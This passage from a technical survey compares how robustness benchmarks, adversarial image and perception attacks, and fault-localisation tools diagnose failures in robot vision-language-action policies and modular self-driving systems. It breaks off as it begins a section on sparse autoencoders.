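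The studies by Guo and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues also have no model in common, and the newer one includes π0.5, the successor to π0. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0 kept 48% of its normal success rate under the execution faults that appeared during the run, while π0.5 kept 95%. This comparison is rough because the π0 in that benchmark was weak, with a normal success rate of 63.8% compared with 96.0% in Guo and colleagues' tests. Still, it suggests that part of the disagreement comes from π0 itself.

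Even the name of a channel can affect the ranking. Chen and colleagues count a late command as an action disturbance. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark for visual disturbances, counts a late camera image as a visual one. On the rail, these would be the same fault. If the controller acts at once on a reading that is n steps old, or computes a command from the current reading and carries it out n steps later, the robot executes

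u(t) = −k·y(t − n)

Its movements are identical in both cases. The match is less exact for a VLA model, because its joint readings may be current while its images are old. But if Chen and colleagues had classified delay as a sensing fault, the mean RR for actions would have risen from 60.8% to about 67%.

Similarly, proprioception's low average in LIBERO-MOR comes mainly from one disturbance, noise in the reported position and angle of the robot's hand, under which the mean RR is 39.1%. Without that disturbance, proprioception would average about 61%, slightly above the average for actions.

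### How the ranking changes with the budget

Chen and colleagues report the success rate for every disturbance at each strength. The following table averages these rates by channel for π0.5, which succeeded 97% of the time without disturbances.

| Channel disturbed | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 73.0% | 71.2% | 58.7% |
| Proprioception | 71.3% | 64.8% | 58.0% |
| Camera images | 70.7% | 57.2% | 40.9% |
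| Instructions | 68.0% | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| Environment | 71.0% | 76.3% | 82.0% |

At the mild setting, π0.5 handles disturbed actions best and disturbed instructions worst. At the strong setting, of the robot's own inputs and outputs, it handles disturbed instructions best and disturbed images worst by far. The mild results are close, so chance could explain much of their order, but it can't explain the 24-point gap between instructions and images at the strong setting.

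"Strong" also means something different in each channel. Strong command disturbances are random noise of 0.1, a delay of five steps or a 20% chance of losing each command. Strong image disturbances include a blur 15 pixels long and a patch that covers 40% of the picture. Strong instruction disturbances include random errors in 24% of the characters. Chen and colleagues chose these sizes separately for each kind of disturbance, so they aren't on a common scale.

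The averages also hide large differences within a channel. Strong motion blur cut π0.5's success rate to 0.5%, while strong brightness changes left it at 74.5%. A benchmark with more lighting tests and fewer blur tests would therefore have ranked vision as more robust.

Some of the loss may not come from the disturbances. π0.5 lost at least 21 points at every mild setting, including JPEG compression at quality 90, which is barely visible. But it lost only 4 points when five extra objects were put on the table, which was the strong version of another test. Other models show a similar drop at mild settings. A difference in how the clean and disturbed runs were set up could explain these drops. It would lower every RR without necessarily changing the order of the channels, so the absolute values are doubtful.

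Two of Guo and colleagues' results for π0 also seem inconsistent. The model never succeeded in one experiment with action noise of 0.1, but it succeeded 31.4% of the time in another with Gaussian noise that had a reported standard deviation of 0.3. The two noise levels are probably on different scales, so it isn't safe to compare either result directly with the 68.5% that π0.5 achieved in LIBERO-MOR with action noise of 0.1.

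### Options for a common scale

The simplest way to compare perturbations across channels is to measure each one as a share of its channel's range. Guo and colleagues used this scale when they gradually increased the noise in each channel. However, equal shares can have very different effects. A 5% change in a pixel's brightness barely alters the picture, while a 5% error in every movement command can make the gripper miss a cup. The scale also doesn't work for instructions, which have no natural range.

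An engineer can instead measure the errors that occur in normal use and set each budget to match, as Shi and colleagues did when they checked their three-degree tilt budget against motion-capture data. By this standard, some settings in LIBERO-MOR look unrealistic. The strong setting for the reported hand position has a standard deviation of 5 cm. Shen and colleagues found that tracking errors of less than a centimetre can spoil a grasp, so a working arm that misjudged its hand's position by 5 cm would hardly be usable. However, the errors have to be measured again for each robot and workplace, and the measurements can miss rare faults.

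Another approach is to increase each disturbance until the robot fails, then compare the sizes that caused failure. LIBERO-MOR gives rough values for the size at which π0.5 succeeds half as often as normal.

| Disturbance | Size at which success falls by half |
|---|---|
| Motion blur | 5 to 9 pixels |
| Patch covering part of the image | 10% to 20% of the image |
| Noise in the reported hand position and angle | 1 to 3 cm, together with 5 to 10° |
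| Delayed commands | 3 to 5 steps |
| Noise in the reported joint angles | more than 0.05 rad (about 3°) |
| Noise in the commands | more than 0.1 |

These sizes don't depend on anyone's choice of "mild" and "strong", but they have different units. Dividing by the field error removes the units:

margin = smallest disturbance that causes failure / largest error expected in use

A margin below 1 means ordinary errors can cause failures. A margin of 10 means the channel is probably safe, even if the policy reacts badly to very large errors in it. For ANYmal's tilt estimate, the margin was about 1, at least when the error was combined with adversarial commands. None of the LIBERO benchmarks reports such margins, because simulation alone can't show how large errors are in the field.

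Fei and colleagues instead ran four models on all their modified tasks and sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels by how often the models succeeded. These levels are useful for comparing a new model with older ones, but they can't show which channel is more fragile, because a task is rated difficult only if models already fail at it.

### Disturbances in pairs

A common scale would still rank the channels one at a time, and the walking experiments showed that a robot can withstand each disturbance alone and fall when two occur together. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, a more heavily tuned version of OpenVLA, with 2,000 runs for each condition. Their measure of interaction is negative exactly when

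RR(A and B) < RR(A) × RR(B)

The right-hand side is the expected RR if each change independently removes its usual share of successes. The measure was consistently negative, so the combinations did more harm than expected from the separate tests.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a much larger effect. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time after one change to the task conditions and 92.5% of the time after one change to the environment. If the effects were independent, it would have succeeded about 69% of the time with both changes, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time.

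That result may reflect the tasks more than the model. All five policies tested on this pair of changes scored between 9.2% and 12.9%, although their scores differed a good deal when each change was applied alone. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so a policy that always succeeded at one and failed at the rest would score 12.5%. The combination may have left one task feasible and made the other seven nearly impossible for any policy. If so, the collapse would not reveal a weakness in the controller.

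### Insensitivity is not robustness

Changing the instruction did relatively little harm in Fei and colleagues' tests. To find out why, they ran OpenVLA-OFT with no instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the suite of tasks that differ in their target object, and it dropped significantly only on the suite of long tasks. The model had apparently learned to recognise most tasks from the scene and do what it had always done there.

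They then changed the goal itself, replacing an instruction to pick up the alphabet soup with one to pick up the tomato sauce, which was in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm often still reached for the original object.

A test of robustness therefore needs both rewordings that leave the task the same, which should not change the robot's behaviour, and rewordings that alter the task, which should. A policy that ignores instructions passes every test of the first kind, so it will score highly on benchmarks that only rephrase the instruction, and an engineer may conclude that language is its strongest channel.

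A model may make little use of the instruction when it chooses a target, yet still produce useless actions when the text has an unfamiliar form. When Chen and colleagues added a single irrelevant clause to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 0.5%. Paraphrases, vague wording and typing errors lowered it much less.

Vision shows the same pattern. *LIBERO-VPro* covers about 196,000 simulated runs of six models, three of them world-action models like those that Li, Yang and Wang attacked. When the target object was hidden from the cameras, average success rates stayed between 81% and 93%. When the experimenters moved the target a little and put another object in its old place, no model succeeded more than about 22% of the time. The models often reached for the place where the target used to be, so their success with the target hidden may not reflect robustness to blocked views.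 On a real arm, the same swap cut π0.5's success rate from 100% to 10% on one task and to zero on another, with ten trials each.

Hiding the area around the gripper reduced success far more than hiding the target did. Average success fell to between 16% and 72%, depending on the model. The models evidently use the image to guide the gripper, even if they rely on memory to decide where to send it. For this reason, *LIBERO-VPro* labels its masking tests "diagnostic" and warns that a high score may reflect learned habits.

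Removing a signal and corrupting it can also give opposite impressions of how much a model uses it. When Chen and colleagues replaced all of π0.5's proprioception with zeros, it still succeeded 70.5% of the time, about as often as under the mildest disturbances. That result alone would suggest that the model hardly uses proprioception, but strong noise in the reported hand position cut its success rate to 31.0%. Perhaps the model treats zeros as missing information and relies on its cameras, but acts on a false position that looks plausible.

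### Random and optimised disturbances

Nearly all the disturbances in these benchmarks are random or fixed in advance, and none was found by searching for its most damaging version. For images, such a search makes a very large difference.

In *How vulnerable is my policy?*, Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied five kinds of policy that learn by imitating demonstrations. For each, they computed a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern that they added to every camera image throughout the run. In one task, a simulated arm had to lift a cube, and in another, called Push-T, it had to push a T-shaped block onto a target.

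| Policy | Lifting: random noise | Lifting: universal pattern | Push-T: random noise | Push-T: universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| VQ-BET | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

The random noise was strong enough for a fair comparison, since its typical size equalled the largest change the pattern could make to any pixel. Most of the policies also lost much of their performance under an optimised perturbation that Patil and colleagues limited to about 1.5% of the brightness range.

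On the lifting task, a fixed pattern did more harm than perturbations recomputed for every image, although in principle the fixed pattern is the weaker attack. Plain behaviour cloning succeeded 48% of the time against recomputed perturbations and Diffusion Policy 25%, but neither ever succeeded against the fixed pattern. The recomputed perturbations push each action as far as possible from the correct one, possibly in a different direction every time, whereas a fixed pattern may push the arm the same way throughout the run. If so, this is the same effect that made a constant offset more harmful than random noise in Guo and colleagues' tests, and the worst disturbance for each step is not always the worst for the whole task.

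Universal patterns are less useful for diagnosis because they can reflect weaknesses shared by many policies. On Push-T, a pattern computed against plain behaviour cloning cut LSTM-GMM's success rate to 0.08, about as low as a pattern computed against LSTM-GMM itself. Diffusion Policy kept success rates between 0.61 and 0.80 under most patterns computed against other policies. If a pattern computed against one policy also defeats another, the cause may be something both policies learned from the same demonstrations, and changing the type of network might not help.

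Jin and colleagues also tested universal patterns on their physical surgical robot and found a similar contrast with random noise. In a suturing task, the three policies had success rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 under random noise, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 under universal patterns. The attack altered only the images, so the policies usually failed even though the robot still received correct readings of its own joints.

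Guo and colleagues' claim that actions are the most fragile channel applies only to random and preset disturbances. Random pixel noise with a standard deviation of 27% of the brightness range left π0 with a success rate of 51.4%, so its vision looks fairly sturdy compared with its actions. But a far smaller optimised pattern can make an imitation-learned policy fail completely. Nobody has yet ranked the channels of a VLA model by how fragile they are to worst-case disturbances, measured on a common scale.

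Randomized smoothing, a common defence, runs the policy on several noisy copies of an image and averages the resulting actions. For Diffusion Policy, it raised success against recomputed perturbations from 25% to 98% on the lifting task but only from 23% to 24% on Push-T. Patil and colleagues suggest that smoothing helped so little on Push-T because a block can often be pushed correctly from more than one side. Averaging a good movement to the left with a good movement to the right may produce a useless movement straight ahead.

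### A repair that affects only vision

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduces BYOVLA, a system that perturbs regions of a camera image to find which ones the model is sensitive to. If a sensitive region is irrelevant to the task, an image editor removes or alters it before the model receives the image. Distracting objects and backgrounds had lowered success on real robots by up to 40%, and BYOVLA recovered nearly all of that loss without retraining the model.

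Guo and colleagues tested the same method on π0 with their 17 disturbances. The method raised the average success rate under image disturbances by 4.0 points. Most of this gain came from dead pixels, where success rose by 22.3 points, while changes in colour became more harmful. The average gain across the other three groups of disturbances was zero.

Editing the image predictably does not help with noise added after the policy has chosen its action. With BYOVLA, OpenVLA's success under disturbed actions stayed at about 17%. The effect under disturbed instructions differed between models. BYOVLA raised success by only about 1 point on π0, but from 55% to 62% on OpenVLA. A cleaner image may help a model that is unsure about the wording to guess the task. Repairing one input can therefore help with faults in another, at least in some models.

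### Training against the worst action noise

Guo and colleagues then tried to make the model more robust. Their training method, also called RobustVLA, has one part for outputs and another for inputs.

The output part uses the way in which π0 learns. In training, the model receives a mixture of a demonstrated action a and random noise z,

a_τ = τ·a + (1 − τ)·z

where τ lies between 0 and 1. From this mixture and the observation o, the network v learns to predict the difference z − a, which allows it to work back from noise to a usable action. Its error is

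L(a) = ‖v(a_τ, o) − (z − a)‖²

For each example, the method takes three gradient steps to search for the change δ to the demonstrated action that makes this error largest, with no component of δ above 0.03. The model then trains on L(a) + L(a + δ), so it learns from both the original action and the worst nearby one.

The method uses prediction error as a proxy for task failure, which can't be measured directly because training uses recordings without a simulator. Guo and colleagues checked this proxy and found that models with a lower worst-case error succeeded more often under action noise, with a correlation of −0.95. But the recordings don't show what happens after a wrong movement, so the training can make the model's output less erratic without giving the model practice in recovering.

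The input part disturbs images and instructions and trains the model to produce the demonstrated action anyway. A selection rule favours the kinds of disturbance that currently raise the error most, but occasionally tries the others. The table gives average success rates for π0, versions trained with only one part, and the full method.

| Channel disturbed | Original π0 | Output part only | Input part only | Both parts |
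|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 44.5% | 52.8% | 48.5% | 53.3% |
| Camera images | 62.6% | 62.0% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| Environment | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Instructions | 80.9% | 80.4% | 77.4% | 88.5% |
| All 17 disturbances | 62.6% | 64.8% | 71.7% | 76.6% |

The full method lowered success only slightly in undisturbed runs, from 96.0% to 95.5%. On a real arm trained with 25 demonstrations, it outperformed π0 by 65.6 points under disturbances. More data narrowed the gap. On one task with 100 demonstrations, the method's success rate was 95% and π0's was 65%.

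Actions remained the weakest channel after training, even though the method targets them directly. The large gain for images is partly because the training disturbances were similar to the test disturbances. Pushes against the arm are a harder test because they were not part of training, and success under them rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

Training on disturbed inputs also improved success under disturbed actions by 4 points, about half as much as training on disturbed actions did. Neither kind of training alone helped with disturbed instructions, but combining them raised success with such instructions by nearly 8 points. If a new training method makes a robot more robust to action noise, that alone does not show that the method corrected a fault in the robot's actions.

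## Experiments on driving systems that corrupt or replace one module

The experiments on VLA models disturbed only the network's inputs and outputs. Many self-driving systems are modular, so an experimenter can also corrupt or replace the messages between modules. The perception module turns camera and laser-scanner data into boxes around nearby vehicles. Prediction estimates where those vehicles will go in the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

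In a simulator, the experimenter knows where every vehicle really is and so can check most modules' outputs. But finding a wrong output doesn't show that it caused a crash. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that each module may run hundreds or thousands of times in one test drive. Most drives contain some wrong outputs, and most of those are harmless.

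### Random errors in one module

In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how harmless errors in a single module are. They took 100 simulated drives that had gone well with Pylot, an open-source driving system, and repeated them with random errors in one module's output. They resized or shifted the perception module's bounding boxes, or moved the points on the predicted or planned paths.

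| Module with errors | Small errors | Moderate errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (10%, 20%, 50%) | 3% failed | 6% failed | 19% failed |
| Prediction (0.1 m, 0.5 m, 1 m) | 1% failed | 17% failed | 45% failed |
| Planning (0.1 m, 0.2 m, 0.5 m) | 3% failed | 15% failed | 31% failed |

The 6% is probably an error, because the three repetitions behind it gave 3%, 1% and 9%, which average 4%. Either way, a module can do fairly badly in its own tests without making the car crash.

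At an equal error of 0.5 m, the car failed in 31% of drives with bad plans and 17% with bad predictions, even though prediction looks more sensitive than planning at the moderate and large settings. The columns therefore can't be used to rank the modules, for the same reason that "mild" and "strong" couldn't be used to rank the channels of a VLA model.

### Perception errors that look harmless

These errors were random, and a search can do far more damage with less. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, turned the usual adversarial problem around. Instead of looking for the most damage within a fixed budget, they looked for the most accurate perception that still leads to a crash:

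maximise m(ŷ, y) subject to r(τ) < 0

Here y is the true sequence of scenes and ŷ is the sequence the planner receives. The score m measures how well the two agree, with 1 for a perfect match. The value r is negative when the resulting drive τ includes a collision.

The search begins by hiding one vehicle from the planner for a whole drive. If the car crashes, the search shortens the period when the vehicle is hidden to roughly the shortest one that still causes a crash. It then restores some of the missing detections with slight errors in position and angle, and keeps a change only if the score rises and the car still crashes.

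The team tested two planners, one that follows a set path and adjusts the car's speed, and one that computes a path by optimisation. Before the tests, the team tuned the system so that the car never crashed in 100 random samples of realistic perception errors per scenario. The results below use a version of the score that also penalises long gaps in detection.

| Scenario | Planner | Missed detections | Average position error | Score |
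|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | Path-following | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |
| Following a car that overtakes | Path-following | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
| Overtaking | Optimisation | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Right turn | Optimisation | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| Left turn | Optimisation | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |

Most of the attacks scored higher than 99% of the results of BEVFusion, then a leading detector, on real driving data. The score averages over every vehicle and every moment, while a crash may depend on one vehicle during a fraction of a second. The errors clustered when the car was close to the vehicle it would hit, and the search left the other vehicles almost untouched.

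An engineer who relied on the score would therefore conclude that perception was not at fault, while one who gave the planner the true positions would see the crash disappear and blame perception. Sadeghi and colleagues think such crashes can reveal weaknesses in the planner, but also that the score is inadequate if people looking at the errors would call them poor perception. I don't think we can decide between these interpretations from the experiment, because nobody has specified how much error a planner should tolerate.

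It is also unclear how often such errors occur on the road. Under a statistical model of BEVFusion's errors, the attacks were fairly likely, but slight random changes to them usually prevented the crash. Each attack therefore works only in a small region of possible errors, and the team had no way to add up the probabilities of all such regions.

### Judging each module by its own inputs

Wang and colleagues wanted crashes that they could trace to one module, so they needed a way to tell when a module had made an error. They allowed for errors that a module inherits from earlier ones, because comparing every output with the truth would attribute some errors to the wrong module. For example, if perception places a car a metre too far left, the prediction for that car will start a metre too far left even if the prediction module works perfectly.

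| Module | What the tool compares | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detected boxes with the true boxes | A value above 0.5 |
| Prediction | Predicted paths with the true later paths, shifted by perception's current error | A value above 0.1 |
| Planning | The planned path with the predicted positions of detected vehicles | Any overlap |
| Control | The car's next position and speed with the planned ones | A value above 0.05 |

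The tool ignores errors made more than half a second before the crash. For example, it misses a car's decision to overtake two seconds before impact if that decision no longer shows up as an error in the last half second.

Some of these measures are questionable. The printed formula for perception is

error = 1 − average of [(D − d)/D × overlap]

where D is the range of the sensors, d is the distance to a vehicle, and the overlap is 1 for a perfectly placed box. The distance factor is meant to give nearby vehicles more weight. But a single vehicle at 60% of the range gets an error of 0.6 even if its box is perfect, which is already above the limit. The average also covers only detected vehicles, so one that perception misses completely adds nothing. If the software follows the printed formula, it may sometimes blame perception for correct work and overlook its worst mistakes.

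The limit for prediction error is strict. In the noise test, errors of up to 0.1 m caused failures in only about 1% of drives, so an error just over the limit is weak evidence that prediction caused a crash.

### Crashes in which only one module errs

The team used these measures to examine crashes that two existing testing tools had found in Pylot. AVFuzzer searches for collisions, and BehAVExplor searches for varied behaviour. In 47 of AVFuzzer's 98 crashes and 190 of BehAVExplor's 265, the errors did not identify a single module as the cause, usually because several modules had erred.

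MoDitector searches specifically for crashes in which the target module errs and the others don't. It gives each simulated drive a score:

score = Σ (target's error − average error of the other modules) − closest distance to another vehicle

The sum covers the last half second. The tool then changes the traffic and weather to raise the score. It makes small changes to promising drives, such as slightly altering another car's speed, and gives the vehicles new routes in unpromising drives.

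| Target module | Crashes found by MoDitector | Crashes found by the best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 18.3 |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 25.3 |
| Planning | 71.7 | 34.3 |
| Control | 14.3 | 7.0 |

The numbers are totals for four traffic scenarios, averaged over three repetitions. Wang and colleagues conclude that control is the most robust module and that the other three need more work. But they note that changes in traffic and weather can't produce the sudden changes in load that engineers use to test controllers. The counts also depend on where the team set the error limits, and measure how easily this search can push one module over its limit, which may have little to do with that module's share of crashes in ordinary driving.

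By design, MoDitector's search also misses any crash that requires errors in two modules, such as a driving failure similar to that of the satellite with two slightly faulty motors. Wang and colleagues plan to extend the tool to such combinations.

### An emergency stop as the correct plan

The team checked its diagnoses by running a substitution test on each crash, starting at the suspected module's first error in the half second before impact.

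| Suspected module | Replacement | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | True boxes from the simulator | 89.2% |
| Prediction | Paths that the other vehicles actually took | 89.3% |
| Planning | Immediate braking | 100% |
| Control | Immediate braking | 100% |

The results for perception and prediction are reasonable evidence, since the simulator can supply the correct output for both modules. Planning has no single correct output, because many paths may be safe. The team instead used the safest action it could think of, an emergency stop.

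But an emergency stop would prevent many crashes regardless of their cause. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, braking saves the pedestrian, but that doesn't show that the planner was at fault. The paper doesn't report the obvious control experiment, which is to brake in the crashes that the tool attributed to perception and prediction. If braking prevented those as well, the two scores of 100% would not be evidence that the tool had found the right module.

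The timing is odd too. A car that brakes hard, at 8 m/s², for half a second travels only one metre less than it would have without braking:

½ × 8 × 0.5² = 1 m

Unless the simulated car brakes much harder than a real one, braking can have prevented only narrow collisions.

Correct perception or prediction did not prevent every crash. Wang and colleagues explain that correct inputs don't guarantee safe decisions by later modules. If so, some later module could cause the remaining crashes without a perception or prediction error, even though the tool had found no error in that module.

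A substitution test is more convincing when the experimenter already knows which component is at fault. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) built idealised substitutes for the components of a driving system and tested them on real bugs and deliberately inserted faults. Their tool identified the right component every time and the right message in more than 98% of cases. This shows that substitution can work well when there is a definite fault to find, but it doesn't settle what to do when every module is slightly wrong.

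### A red truck in a roundabout

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) changes the car's settings instead of its modules' outputs. Given a crash or a needless emergency stop, the method searches for the object that triggered the failure and a setting that would have prevented it.

Their main example is LAV, a research system that won a simulated driving competition in 2021. LAV was driving through a roundabout when it suddenly stopped, which could have led to a rear-end collision. The method proceeds in four steps:

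1. It replays the recorded positions of all the vehicles in a simulator, so that the stop happens again.
2. It keeps the car's software fixed and looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the stop. When it removed a red truck ahead, the car drove through.
3. It compares the messages between modules in the runs with and without the truck. For each kind of message, it calculates what share of the contents differs and finds the moment when this share jumps above the usual noise. It then works backwards from the control commands to the module whose messages diverged earliest, which here was perception.
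4. It changes only the settings that belong to this module, until one of the changes prevents the stop.

LAV uses a neural network to estimate, from a camera image, the probability that the car should brake, and it brakes whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1. The truck looked a little like a red traffic light, so the estimate stayed around 0.2. When Feng and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.5, the car drove through the roundabout. Raising its speed limit from 35 to 50 km/h made no difference.

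The method rejects settings that change how the car drives before the incident, because otherwise it could prevent every crash by keeping the car parked. This rule would not have excluded the emergency stops in the MoDitector tests, since those began only at the last moment.

The team sorted 144 incidents from earlier studies into 12 types and tried the method on them. It found a setting for ten types, which cover 137 of the incidents. In the remaining two types, other vehicles hit the car from the side or from behind, or LAV had no possible route and ran into a kerb or vegetation. Feng and colleagues attribute these incidents to features the systems lacked.

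Comparing messages saves a lot of work by narrowing the search to one module. Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, has 1,114 settings, with between 55 and 222 in each of its four main modules. When the team searched without narrowing to one module, it found no suitable setting in 12 hours.

### Does the setting that prevents a crash cause it?

Raising LAV's threshold prevents the stop, so the old threshold passes the but-for test. The network's estimate passes too, because the car would have driven on if the network had given the truck a probability of 0.05. Feng and colleagues change settings but not the network's trained weights, so their method will identify a setting as the cause whenever changing it happens to prevent the failure. The Bayesian methods described earlier have the same weakness when the true fault is missing from their list of possible faults.

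In this case an engineer could investigate further, because the network's probability can be checked against how often braking is needed. Among scenes given a probability of 0.2, the car should need to brake in about one in five. If it needs to brake far less often, the network is overestimating the danger. If the rate is about one in five, the network's estimate is accurate, and the remaining question is how many needless stops to accept for each necessary one, which rerunning the roundabout cannot answer.

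Another incident shows the risk of treating such a setting as the cause. On a road with an unusual shape, LAV stopped for the wrong traffic light, and the method prevented the stop by raising the same threshold to 0.9. With that setting, LAV would ignore a red light if its network estimated only an 85% probability that it should brake. To check for side effects, the team made 200 slightly altered versions of the original incidents, and the new settings did better on them than the old ones. But these were variations on needless stops, so they probably included few situations in which the car needed to stop. Feng and colleagues say that their method can help engineers tune a system but does not fix it, and that a person still has to work out why a setting matters.

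I am also not sure how much the third step reveals. It looks for the module whose messages diverge first, but the two runs differ because the method changed the scene. If the method removes a truck, perception's messages should differ even if perception works perfectly. In three of the 12 types of incident, the method switched off an object or changed a traffic light, and in all three it identified perception. When it only adjusted a vehicle's position, angle or speed, it mostly identified planning or prediction. Perception did contribute to the incidents with the truck and the traffic light, so the diagnosis may be right, but the method might have reached the same diagnosis even if perception had worked correctly.

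### A planner that ignored uncertainty

Sometimes the modules work more or less as intended and the fault lies in how one uses the other's output. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, found such a case in OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. They simulated ten-second motorway drives among five other vehicles and varied the weather and the behaviour of the traffic. Because dangerous situations were rare, they used a search that concentrates on them and then corrects the statistics for this bias. About one simulation in 10,000 ended in a crash or came within a tenth of a second of one, equivalent to one such event every 1,250 miles.

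The camera system at first seemed responsible, because the failures tended to occur in heavy rain or with the sun shining straight into the lens. The team then examined the messages inside OpenPilot during one of the sunlit crashes. Before the sun dazzled the camera, the perception module had located the car ahead with little uncertainty. Afterwards, its output correctly showed high uncertainty about the car's position, and its best estimate of that position moved forward, away from OpenPilot's own car. The planner made a plan that was safe for that estimate but took too little account of the uncertainty, and OpenPilot accelerated into the car ahead.

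Suppose the car ahead is 20 m away and perception reports 40 m, give or take 20 m. The estimate is wrong, but the true distance is within the stated range. The planner uses only the 40 m figure, speeds up and crashes. Correcting the estimate would have prevented the crash, and so would a planner that slowed down to allow for the low end of the range. Substitution tests would therefore show both modules to be causes.

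MoDitector's measures would probably attribute the failure to perception alone. The box around the car ahead was in the wrong place, and the planned path touched no vehicle at its estimated position, so the planner would have an error of zero. The planner's error measure has no term for uncertainty. A drawback of judging each module relative to its inputs is that a planner can avoid every reported obstacle and still misuse the perception output.

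Norden and colleagues suggest improving the camera system and making the planner more conservative when perception is uncertain. They argue that testing either module alone would not have revealed the problem. Most real cars with OpenPilot also have radar, which the simulator could not reproduce, so some of these crashes might not happen on the road.

### Diagnosis without rerunning the crash

Substitution requires a simulator that can repeat the crash, and after a real accident there may be only a recording. In *ACAV*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) look for the cause using only the recorded messages. They inserted faults into Apollo and tested their tool on 1,206 simulated crashes. The tool correctly identified causal events in 96.44% of the crashes that began with a prediction fault and 85.73% of those that began with a planning fault.

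Sun and colleagues used their method on 110 crashes of the unmodified Apollo driving system. It found problems in 103 of them, but rarely only one. It listed 264 problems in total, or about 2.6 per explained crash, including wrong predictions, unsafe plans and skidding. In one crash, Apollo overtook a vehicle at a junction after failing to predict the path of another vehicle. By the time it predicted that path correctly, it was travelling at 39 km/h with less than 14 m to spare. It then correctly decided to give way, but too late to avoid the crash. Sun and colleagues list the failed prediction, the decision to overtake and the car's skidding as causes.

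A list like this may mix the original fault with its consequences. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) try to separate them in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their system, HINT, uses language models to propose a faulty module, then checks the proposal against the recording. For each suspicious output, it checks whether the module's inputs explain the output and whether the output fits what happened next. It then classifies the output as the source of the failure, an effect passed down from another module, a reaction that compensates for a problem, or a coincidence.

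One example is a real bug in Apollo. The car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. A faulty filter in the prediction module had discarded the other vehicle's most likely path, so the planner received predictions that the vehicle would get in the way. Someone watching would probably blame too cautious a planner instead.

HINT identified the right module for eight of nine real bugs. Across these and 63 inserted faults, it did better than ACAV and a baseline modelled on MoDitector's error measures. According to Zheng and colleagues, such measures tend not to distinguish errors a module inherits from errors it introduces. MoDitector's allowance for inherited errors evidently doesn't solve this completely, although the team built the baseline themselves and ran it on a different driving system.

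The test included only nine bugs, and it left out perception faults because reliable examples are hard to reproduce. HINT also assumes that one module is the main cause of a failure. This held in the test cases, which each contained one known fault, but Pylot's crashes suggest that errors in several modules at once are common.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system for self-driving heavy vehicles, cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software. The failures often involved several communicating components even when engineers could fix them by changing a single file. Counting the modules that misbehave before a crash may therefore overstate how many need repair.

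Some end-to-end driving systems still allow a limited version of this analysis. UniAD is a single trained network, but it has separate stages for tracking vehicles, forecasting their movements and planning. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts UniAD's collisions by stage, and attributes a collision to planning only if tracking and forecasting both worked. This rule is easy to apply, but it would rule out a planner like OpenPilot's as the cause whenever an earlier stage had made a mistake.

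## Experiments inside the policy network

Engineers can check UniAD's stages separately because its designers trained each one to output something specific. Most VLA models have no such stages. An engineer with access to the weights can still record and change every number inside the network while the robot works, but nothing labels what each number represents. At each step, one layer of OpenVLA produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every token, which may be an image patch, a word of the instruction or part of the next action.

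Reading information from a network is easier than showing that the network uses it. *STAGE* (2026) proposes a rule for locating failures to follow an instruction. If the intended target cannot be recovered from the image and the instruction, the problem lies in perception or language. If it can, but the actions barely respond when the instruction changes, the problem lies in the step from meaning to action. OpenVLA showed the second pattern. However, the main target signal came from a separate vision-language model, so it shows that the information was available to OpenVLA but not that OpenVLA extracted it.

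### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation rarely has a meaning that a person could name. Networks seem to represent more quantities than a layer has activations, so each quantity is spread over many activations, each of which helps represent many other quantities. Researchers call this superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths αᵢ, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from fixed directions uᵢ and a constant b:

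x̂ = b + Σ αᵢ·uᵢ

Each direction, together with its strength, is a feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ αᵢ

The squared error keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the penalty λ keeps most strengths at zero. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (0.6, 0.8) from the first two with strengths 0.6 and 0.8, at a penalty of 1.4λ, or from the third with strength 1, at a penalty of λ, so training favours the third.

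This preference is an assumption about how the policy stores information. Sutter and colleagues proved that some such assumption is necessary. If the assumption is wrong, the features may not correspond to anything the policy computes.

### Naming features by a fixed rule

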